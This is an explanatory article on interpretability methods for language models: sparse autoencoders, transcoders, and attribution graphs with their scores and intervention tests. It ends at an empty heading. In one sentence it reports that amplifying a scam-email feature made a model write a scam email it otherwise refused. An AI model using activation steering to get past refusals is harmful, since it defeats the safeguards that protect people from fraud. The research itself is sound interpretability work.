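# Transcoders and attribution graphs after sparse autoencoders: how they work, how they spread and what they have been used for

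## Sparse autoencoders and what they left unexplained

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A language model learns its procedures during training, which stores them in billions of numerical weights. To make a model's internal state readable, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts the long list of numbers the model has computed at some point into a short list of active "features", many of which match concepts a person can name. SAEs dominated this kind of work in 2023 and 2024. Because of their limits, part of the field then turned to two related tools: transcoders, which imitate a piece of the model's computation, and attribution graphs, which map how features combine to produce one particular output.

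### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at one token can take in material from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector; each computes an update and adds it:

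vector after attention = vector entering the layer + outputs of the attention heads

vector leaving the layer = vector after attention + MLP(vector after attention)

The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and every update so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this sum the residual stream and described every layer as reading from it and writing to it. Researchers call the vector at a given layer and token position an activation.

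The MLP computes its output in three steps. First, it multiplies its input by a matrix, which gives one number for each of its neurons, usually thousands of them. Then it passes each number through a simple nonlinear function. The simplest is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Finally, it multiplies the results by a second matrix and adds the product to the residual stream. The nonlinear function makes the MLP hard to interpret. Without it, the two matrices could be combined into one, whose entries would give the effect of each input on each output.

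### Why neurons are hard to read

Examining what activates each neuron is the obvious way to understand an MLP, but it mostly gives confusing results in language models, though some researchers have since argued that neurons are interpretable after all. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, described a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to unrelated inputs like these are called polysemantic.

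A leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which assumes that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more that are almost at right angles. A model could use these extra directions to store more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts would then interfere with each other, because when one is active, others with overlapping directions look slightly active too. If most concepts are absent most of the time, as "Korean text" is absent from most English web pages, this interference rarely causes problems.

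In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were usually zero, it stored additional ones despite the interference between them. With 20 features and five dimensions, the extra features appeared gradually as sparsity rose, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions. A version without the ReLU never stored extra features, because it could not filter out the small false signals caused by interference.

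If concepts lie along directions that do not line up with neurons, each neuron takes part in many concepts, so we would expect to find polysemantic neurons. They can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues worked through a case with a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token correctly and otherwise has to guess among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two of the four, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because the polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, they gave up on training models with cleaner neurons and instead tried to separate the features in ordinary models' activations after training.

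Researchers have not settled how closely real language models follow the toy picture. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's main groups, left open whether the hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x, the encoder computes how active each feature is:

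fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector that detects feature i, and bᵢ is a learned offset. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned feature directions dᵢ, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

There are many more features than dimensions in x, often by a factor of tens or hundreds. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise, on average over a very large set of activations, the loss

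‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most features to zero on any given input, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

In a made-up example with three dimensions and six features, the activation is x = (3.1, 1.8, 4.0) and the constant is zero. The encoder gives 5 for a feature that responds to text about bridges, 2 for one that responds to French, and negative numbers for the other four, which the ReLU turns into zeros. A reader can now interpret x, whose three numbers meant nothing on their own, as "strongly about bridges, and in French". The bridge feature has the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the French feature has (0, 1, 0).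 The decoder adds 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3, 0, 4) and 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (0, 2, 0) to get (3, 2, 4). This differs from x by 0.1 in the first dimension and 0.2 in the second, so the squared error is 0.05. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × (5 + 2) = 0.07 and the total loss is 0.12.

Two features were active here. The average of this count over many tokens is L0, the standard measure of sparsity. The penalty in the loss is an imperfect proxy for L0 because it also shrinks the activations of features that should be active. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can set L0 directly by choosing k.

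### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs on eight billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers studied one set of 4,096 features closely. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron that most closely matched the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the feature to zero made the model's predictions of Arabic text worse, which showed that the feature affected the model's output. The researchers had chosen this feature partly because Arabic script is easy to check for, and most features can't be tested as cleanly.

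Until May 2024, it was unclear whether any of this would work on a commercial model. That month, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported training three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of the time. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. The researchers also used features for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour through its activations. When they held a feature for scam emails at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote a scam email that it otherwise refused to write.

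A month later Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. They also reduced the share of features that never fired, which had grown with SAE size. In Anthropic's largest SAE, 65% of features had never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 7% in OpenAI's.

Even after scaling up sparse autoencoders, Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that the model had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. They expected that finding all of them, at every layer, would take much more computing power than training the model had. They also had no way to tell how good a dictionary of features was, because reconstruction and sparsity are only proxies for what a person can understand.

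### Representation without computation

Even if those problems were fixed, a perfect SAE at layer 10 would list only the concepts present at layer 10, and a second one at layer 11 would list only those at layer 11. Neither would show how the model got from the first list to the second. Sharkey and colleagues count this among the method's basic limits, because SAEs decompose the activations that go into and come out of a mechanism but not the mechanism itself.

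In the one-layer model of 2023 this had hardly mattered. Nothing came after the MLP except the output, so a feature's effect on the prediction was close to a fixed multiple of its activation. In a deeper model, features pass through the MLPs of later layers, and their effects no longer scale so simply. An SAE feature is a direction that generally affects a very large number of neurons, and each neuron sums its inputs from all active features before applying its nonlinearity. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the strengths of two features. Raising a from 0 to 1 changes nothing if b is 0, but raises the output from 0 to 1 if b is 1. The contribution of a therefore depends on b, and a real neuron has far more than two inputs. A later feature then depends on the combined output of thousands of such neurons.

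*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why it is hard to trace how one feature affects another through an MLP. A researcher can measure the effect on a single input, by altering the earlier feature and watching the later one or by taking a gradient, but the result holds only for that input. If the test shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a feature after the MLP, it doesn't show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the later feature sometimes stays off when the Polish-surname feature is active. Averaging over many inputs hides what mattered in any one of them. The paper proposes replacing the MLP with a transcoder, so that the path between features no longer runs through the MLP's neurons.

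Superposition also makes the connections between features hard to interpret. When thousands of features share the same dimensions, almost any two will appear to be linked in the model's weights, whether or not the model uses the link. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) wrote in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding these spurious links was Anthropic's main reason for studying attribution graphs, which explain one example at a time rather than mapping the whole model.

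### The cost of inserting an SAE

Another complaint was that SAEs did not reconstruct activations very well. The usual test is to replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Researchers often reported the result as the share of loss recovered, relative to setting that activation to zero. By this measure, OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 achieved a seemingly high 98.2%.

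Gao and colleagues argued that the baseline makes SAEs look better than they are. Wiping out the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 12.0 for the damaged one and 2.2 for the one with the SAE, then the SAE has recovered 98% of the loss. But an increase of 0.2 is large for a strong model, because each further small drop in loss takes a large multiple of the compute. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 with one SAE inserted at one layer was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Following a computation through the whole model takes many SAEs, and their errors may well add up.

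The figure shows that the SAE's features leave out a lot of what the model relies on, though not that the features it finds are wrong. Later work has not eliminated the problem. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) still described the rise in loss as significant. They proposed fine-tuning the language model to work with the SAE, which slightly changes the model being studied.

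*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives another reason to distrust good scores. In the middle layers of the models tested, a few enormous values make a single direction account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well will score well even if it reconstructs the rest badly. The paper's SAEs for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Across the models, the share missed outside the dominant direction ranged from 12% to 33%. These were small SAEs, with 64 active features and only four times as many features as dimensions, so larger ones would presumably do better. Training the SAE without the dominant direction cut the error by a third in Qwen and by less than 5% in the other models tested.

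Transcoders are also approximations, and they raise the same concern. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues nonetheless used them to build attribution graphs for an 18-layer model, and a companion paper applied the method to the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Did these newer methods spread differently from sparse autoencoders, and did they inform more decisions about how to train, evaluate, release or monitor a model?

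## How a transcoder and an attribution graph are built

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation it receives. To build an attribution graph, researchers train transcoders for every MLP in a model, substitute them for the MLPs, and calculate for one prompt how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.

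### Two training objectives

Dunefsky and colleagues give both networks the encoder and decoder described above, so the output is c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ in both cases. The losses differ in a single term:

SAE: ‖x − output‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

transcoder: ‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

(This version of the sparsity penalty omits the length ‖dᵢ‖.) Suppose an MLP turns the vector (3.1, 1.8, 4.0) from the earlier example into (0.2, −1.0, 2.1). Given the original vector, a perfect SAE would return it unchanged, and a perfect transcoder would return the MLP's output.

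An SAE feature that detects bridges has to put "bridge" back into the reconstruction, so its encoder and decoder represent roughly the same concept. Because a transcoder is trained to predict the MLP's output, its features can detect one concept and write another. For example, a feature might respond to Dallas in the MLP's input and add Texas to the output, which makes it an if-then rule about what the MLP does. Each of the MLP's own neurons also detects a pattern and writes a vector, but a transcoder has many more features than the MLP has neurons, and the sparsity penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token.

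*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source library for building attribution graphs, uses one formula for both SAEs and transcoders. The only choices are where in the model the network reads activations and which activations it has to reproduce.

### The fixed and variable parts of a link

To calculate how much a feature i in one layer contributes to a feature j in a later layer, we start from feature j's value before the ReLU, which is eⱼ · x′ + bⱼ. Here x′ is the vector that enters feature j's MLP, and it is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier attention heads and MLPs. The dot product of eⱼ with x′ is therefore the sum of its dot products with each of these terms, so each earlier component makes a separate contribution to feature j.

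The MLP in feature i's layer contributes eⱼ · MLP(x). If the transcoder is a good approximation, Σ fₖ(x) dₖ can take the place of MLP(x), apart from a constant, and the contribution breaks up again into one term for each transcoder feature. The term for feature i is

contribution of i to j = fᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor is the activation of feature i, which depends on the prompt. The second is the product of one feature's decoder and the other's encoder. It contains only learned numbers, so it is the same for every prompt.

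Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the bridge feature has the decoder (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a later feature for San Francisco has the encoder (1, 0.3, 0.5). Their dot product is 0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = 1. The bridge feature therefore contributes 5 to the San Francisco feature when its activation is 5, and 2 when its activation is 2. Through the original MLP, the size of the effect would have depended on everything else active at the time.

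This partly answers the question about Polish surnames, because a researcher can rank all earlier features by dᵢ · eⱼ and check whether one for English surnames is also near the top, without running any prompts. Researchers can also multiply a feature's encoder vector by the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary. Dunefsky and colleagues call the result a de-embedding, and it shows how strongly each token would activate the feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames.

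The formula applies only when feature j is active. If the feature's total input is negative, the ReLU returns zero, so the sum of the contributions has no further effect.

Links between different token positions need one more step, because only attention moves information from one position to another. An attention head takes the vector at an earlier position s, multiplies it by a fixed matrix W, and scales the result by an attention weight α, which sets how much the current position takes in from s. The head's contribution to feature j from that position is therefore

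α × (W xₛ) · eⱼ = α × xₛ · (Wᵀeⱼ)

The vector Wᵀeⱼ works like an encoder at the earlier position, and the method can continue from there. But the attention weight α depends on the vectors at both positions in a complicated way. Dunefsky and colleagues follow standard practice and take the attention weights as given, so their analysis covers what information a head moves but not why it attended to that position.

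Researchers find a circuit by starting from one feature and tracing its largest contributors, then the largest contributors to those, and so on, dropping small contributions at each step.

### Transcoders that write to many layers

In that work, each feature writes only to the MLP output of its own layer, an arrangement now known as a per-layer transcoder (PLT). Ameisen and colleagues instead used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let xₗ be the residual stream at layer l and yₗ the output of that layer's MLP. A feature i in layer l has the activation

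aᵢ = JumpReLU(eᵢ · xₗ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise turns it into zero. Each feature has a separate decoder dᵢ(l) for every layer l that it writes to. The CLT rebuilds the output of the MLP at layer l from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷₗ = Σ aᵢ dᵢ(l), summed over all features i in layers 1 to l

For a PLT, the sum would run over the features of layer l alone. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes a library for training CLTs, gives both formulas with a constant offset in each. The only real difference between them is the range of the sum.

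Ameisen and colleagues train all layers together with the loss

Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(γ ‖Dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

Here Dᵢ is the vector formed by joining all of feature i's decoders end to end, and the researchers choose λ and γ. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off near 1. An ordinary penalty is twice as large for an activation of 6 as for one of 3, which is why it shrinks strong activations. If γ‖Dᵢ‖ is 1, the tanh penalty is 0.995 for an activation of 3 and only about 0.005 higher for an activation of 6. The tanh penalty is therefore closer to L0, the number of active features.

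Letting features write to later layers can shorten the paths in an attribution graph. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and older information would fade in comparison unless later layers kept amplifying it. With PLTs, every layer that amplifies a concept needs its own feature for it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features in the PLT graph. The CLT reduced them to first-layer features that wrote to all later layers. Shorter paths are easier to follow and have fewer places where a missing feature would break them.

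A CLT needs many decoders. In a model with 17 MLPs, a feature in the first MLP layer has 17 decoders and a feature in the last has one, for an average of nine if the features are spread evenly. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours to train on a single H100, a data-centre chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version and 5 million features, they estimated 3,844 hours. Their own largest CLTs had 10 million features for the 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

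### The replacement model and its local version

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP swapped for the trained features. Attention works as before, but at each layer the features read the residual stream and ŷₗ replaces the MLP's output. The result is a complete language model that can process any prompt.

The replacement model also performs noticeably worse than the original. Its features were trained on the original model's activations, but here they receive activations that already contain errors from earlier layers, so the errors compound. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, so a graph of its computation would often explain an answer the original didn't give.

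For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They first run the original model and record its MLP outputs, its attention weights, and the numbers by which its normalisation steps divide. Then they make two changes to the replacement model. They add an error term to the reconstruction at every layer and token position:

error = yₗ − ŷₗ

and they hold the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at the recorded values. Because ŷₗ plus the error is exactly yₗ, every layer now receives the same input as in the original model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction with PLTs, points out that the two models behave identically only on that input, since the error terms come from it. On a different prompt they would be the wrong corrections.

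Holding those values fixed also makes direct effects linear. The three main sources of nonlinearity in a transformer are its MLPs, attention weights and normalisation. The features replace the MLPs. Attention weights depend on the activations, but once they are constants, a head multiplies each vector by a fixed matrix and adds up the results. Normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its size to keep it at a standard scale. In a simplified version, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If an earlier feature doubles the first number, the length rises to about 7.2, and normalisation changes both numbers. With the divisor held at 5, the second number stays at 0.8 and the first doubles to 1.2, so the feature's effect is proportional to its strength.

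The only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds. Between one feature's output and the next feature's threshold, the computation uses only addition and multiplication by constants, even when the path crosses several layers and attention heads. Effects that pass through a third feature can still be nonlinear, because that feature may switch on or off.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph shows the computation of the local replacement model on its prompt. It has four types of node:

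- An embedding node stands for the starting vector of one token in the prompt.
- A feature node stands for one feature that is active at one token position. A feature that is active at three positions has three nodes.
- An error node stands for the error term at one layer and position.
- An output node stands for a candidate next token, or more precisely for its logit, the score that the model converts into a probability.

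By default, the library by Hanna and colleagues uses the ten most likely next tokens as output nodes, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95% of the probability.

Edges run from embedding, feature and error nodes to feature and output nodes. Nothing leads into an error node, because by definition the error is whatever the features did not account for. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

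A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the virtual weight, the amount by which the target's input would rise if the source's activation rose by one. The virtual weight takes the fixed product of decoder and encoder and extends it to every direct route between the two features. A route can start from any of the source's decoders that write before the target's layer. At each layer it either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector as it is, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's matrix and by the recorded attention weight.

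An edge might connect a Texas feature at the word "Dallas" to a feature at the end of the prompt that promotes the word "Austin". Because the two features are at different positions, only attention can connect them. Suppose one head does so with an attention weight of 0.5, the decoder, the head's matrix and the encoder together contribute a factor of 1.5, and the Texas feature has an activation of 4. Ignoring normalisation, the edge weight is 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3. On a prompt where the head's attention weight was 0.1 and the other values were the same, the edge weight would be 0.6.

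All the edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold, apart from any constant offset. Earlier methods for connecting SAE features either switched off each active feature in turn and reran the model, or used gradients as a rough estimate. In an attribution graph, a single backward pass from a target, the same kind of calculation used in training, gives the exact weights of all its incoming edges. Each target needs its own pass, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features.

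### A toy graph for Dallas

Researchers have built attribution graphs for prompts like "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", whose answer is Austin. A made-up graph with five nodes is enough to show the arithmetic. It has one embedding node (Dallas), two features (Texas and say-Austin, which promotes the word "Austin"), one output node for "Austin", and one error node that stands in for all the error terms. It leaves out the other words of the prompt.

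The first step is to normalise the edges. For each node, researchers take the absolute values of its incoming edges and divide them by their total, so that the inputs sum to 1. If Texas receives 4 from Dallas and 1 from error, the normalised inputs are 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose the whole graph looks like this:

| Target | From Dallas | From Texas | From say-Austin | From error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.8 | – | – | 0.2 |
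| say-Austin | 0.1 | 0.6 | – | 0.3 |
| Output "Austin" | – | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The strength of a path is the product of its edges. Three paths lead from the prompt to the output:

- Dallas → Texas → say-Austin → output: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336
- Dallas → Texas → output: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160
- Dallas → say-Austin → output: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.070

They add up to 0.566. Four paths start from error:

- error → say-Austin → output: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210
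- error → output: 0.1
- error → Texas → say-Austin → output: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.084
- error → Texas → output: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.040

These add up to 0.434, and the two totals sum to 1, so about 57% of the influence on the answer traces back to the word "Dallas" through features a person can name. The other 43% comes from parts of the computation that the features did not reproduce.

The output's immediate inputs look much better, with only 10% coming from error. Most of the unexplained influence enters further back, and nearly half of the total enters directly at the say-Austin feature. Something other than Texas and Dallas is helping to activate that feature, but the graph doesn't show what. It could be something uninteresting, such as a general tendency to name a city after "is", or a second way of getting to Austin that doesn't involve Texas.

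The split measures how much influence passes along each path, whether it pushes for the answer or against it, because taking absolute values removes the signs. Inputs of 4 and −1 give the same normalised values as inputs of 4 and 1, although the feature's total input is 3 in the first case and 5 in the second. The 0.434 is not the probability that the explanation is wrong, or the amount by which the probability of "Austin" would fall without the error terms.

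A real graph has too many paths to list by hand. Ameisen and colleagues put the normalised inputs into a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entries of A² then give the summed strength of all two-step paths, those of A³ the three-step paths, and so on. The matrix

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

contains the total influence of every node on every other node. If there are several output nodes, they average a node's influence over them, weighted by the probability of each token.

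### The replacement score and the completeness score

The replacement score is one of two scores that summarise how much of a graph runs through features. It is the share of the influence on the outputs that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. In the toy graph it is 0.566.

The completeness score takes each node separately. It asks what share of the node's direct input comes from something other than an error node, and averages these shares over all nodes that have inputs, weighted by each node's influence on the output. In the toy graph the shares are 0.8 for Texas, 0.7 for say-Austin and 0.9 for the output. Texas has an influence of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62, say-Austin has 0.7, and the output counts as 1. The weighted average is

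(0.62 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.9) / (0.62 + 0.7 + 1) = 0.81

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit for steps that are partly explained. Each step of this graph is mostly explained, but the unexplained parts accumulate from one step to the next, and only the replacement score includes that accumulation along the whole path. A completeness of 0.81 quoted alone could easily mislead readers into thinking the graph explains more than it does.

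Both scores also depend on what counts as explained. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and graphs, can score a hand-picked part of a graph. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), it then counts only the features that the user has put into groups and treats influence through any other feature as unexplained, so these scores are not comparable with those for a full graph.

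The training loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction and includes neither score. Draye and colleagues tried to train a CLT directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, since around a hundred features may be active at each token position. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues first rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its normalised weight by the influence of its target node, and keep the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total score. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

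They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. The version of the *circuit-tracer* library packaged on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, uses the same two values as defaults. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) kept the node threshold at 80% but lowered the edge threshold to 95%. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, lowering the node threshold from 95% to 80% reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55. Completeness, with the pruned nodes counted as error, fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

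Long prompts are harder to graph because the number of nodes grows with every token. One workaround is to calculate only part of the graph, starting from the output and always expanding the most influential node found so far. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* stopped at 7,500 feature nodes. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) instead averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation before extracting features with SAEs. Their graphs have a set of nodes for each turn instead of each token, so they lose all detail about individual words.

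In the last reduction, a person groups nodes that play the same role, as several nodes in a pruned graph often do. In a graph for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", whose acronym the 18-layer model completed with "DAG", three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. For this prompt, it only mattered that the word starts with D, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues merged them into a supernode with a single label. The edge between two supernodes combines the edges between their members, with more weight on target features that get most of their input from outside their own group.

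Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, for instance by clustering features with similar decoders, but no method covered all the cases they needed. The boxes in a published diagram therefore reflect a researcher's judgement about which differences matter. The diagrams also leave out parts of the graph that seem uninteresting, such as features that only indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to calculate scores for these simplified diagrams.

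### Weights that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph explains one prompt. The fixed part of each link seems to promise more than that, namely a map of how features affect each other in general. For a CLT, the part of the virtual weight that stays within the residual stream is

V(i→j) = Σₗ dᵢ(l) · eⱼ

summed over the layers from feature i's own up to the one just before feature j's. Ameisen and colleagues call weights like this global, because they do not depend on the prompt.

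In practice most of them are hard to interpret, because superposition fills the weights with the spurious links described earlier, an effect known as interference. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no visible relation to games. They also checked which connected pairs in a sample of 1,000 features were ever active together across about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion belonged to pairs that were never active together. Despite their large weights, these links don't affect what the model does, at least on text like the sample.

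One remedy is to scale each weight by how strongly the source is active when the target is active:

adjusted weight = V(i→j) × mean(aᵢ aⱼ) / mean(aⱼ)

If two features have V = 3 but are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. If V is only 0.5 but the source averages 4 when the target is active, the adjusted weight is 2. With this correction, the game feature's top connections made much more sense. But a tiny weight can now rank high just because two features often occur together. The correction also hides inhibition. A feature that reliably switches another off is never active at the same time, so its adjusted weight is zero, however important the link is.

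The other remedy is to study a narrow task. For sums of two numbers below 100, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on such sums and found that most of the connections between them made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 fed into features for answers that end in 5. No comparable map exists for the whole model. Attribution graphs avoid the problem by including only features active on the prompt.

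### Testing a graph by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a set of hypotheses about the original model and test them by changing features in that model. If the toy graph is right, suppressing the Texas feature should weaken the say-Austin feature and make the answer "Austin" less likely. To suppress a feature, they recalculate its contribution to the MLP outputs at a lower activation and put the changed outputs into the original model.

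Subtracting a cross-layer feature takes some care. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3. In the original model, part of the output at layer 3 may be a response to the output at layer 2, so subtracting the feature at both layers while the model runs would remove that part twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching. The researcher picks a range of layers, calculates all the changed MLP outputs in that range once, and holds them fixed, so that only the layers after the range can react. Iterative patching recalculates the features within the range as well. It captures more of the knock-on effects but also accumulates errors, because the activations go through the encoder and decoder repeatedly.

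Part of any such test is bound to succeed. The researchers keep the attention weights fixed during the intervention, so the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost entirely from the same decoders and encoders that determined the edge's weight. Suppressing the Texas feature will therefore weaken the say-Austin feature more or less automatically. The informative result is whether the answer shifts as the graph predicts after the original model's MLPs process the change.

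Researchers choose the size of the intervention by trial and error. Setting a feature to zero often has little effect, so they usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value. On a real Dallas prompt, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4. Ameisen and colleagues suspect negative multiples are necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism, and the rest continues to work during the test.

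### What an exact match guarantees

The local replacement model gives exactly the same outputs as the original model on the prompt researchers built it for, because of its error terms. The outputs would match with any transcoder, however bad. If every feature were stuck at zero, the error terms would equal the MLP outputs, and the two models' outputs would still be the same. But the graph would then consist almost entirely of error, and its replacement score would normally be low. Researchers can therefore use the scores, but not the match alone, to detect a transcoder that reproduces little of the model's activity.

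But even a perfect score would not show that the features work the way the original MLPs do. The neuron from the earlier example, ReLU(a + b − 1), needs both inputs. Suppose that in all the training text, a is either 0 or 1, and b is 1 whenever a is 1. A transcoder could then learn a feature that copies a and ignores b. Its output would always be correct on that text, its error terms would be zero, and the graph would show a as the only cause. Training would never correct this, because the loss depends only on outputs.

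Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their CLTs can differ from the original model in this way, and the Copenhagen prompt may be an example. In the PLT graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange, because the early features write directly to all the later layers. If the original model uses this back-and-forth, the CLT graph is less faithful than the PLT graph, though it is shorter and easier to read. In the neuron example, one could test for a difference by setting b to zero in the original model while leaving a at 1. The neuron's output would fall to zero, while the transcoder feature would stay at 1.

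## Measurements of how well transcoders reproduce a model

Error terms guarantee an exact match with the original model, so to measure how much the features contribute, researchers have to either remove the error terms and see what changes, or calculate how much of each graph runs through them.

The most common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. For an MLP output y, its average ȳ over many tokens, and a transcoder's output ŷ, it is

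FVU = mean ‖y − ŷ‖² / mean ‖y − ȳ‖²

A perfect transcoder has an FVU of 0%, and one that always returns the average output has an FVU of 100%. FVU counts all errors of the same size equally, whether or not they affect what the model does next. Researchers therefore also put transcoders into the model and compare its predictions with the original model's. They can measure the rise in loss, the share of prompts on which the top token stays the same, or the KL divergence, which compares the two models' next-token probabilities and is zero if they are identical.

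These tests are much harder when transcoders replace every MLP at once, because their errors compound.

### Early comparisons with sparse autoencoders

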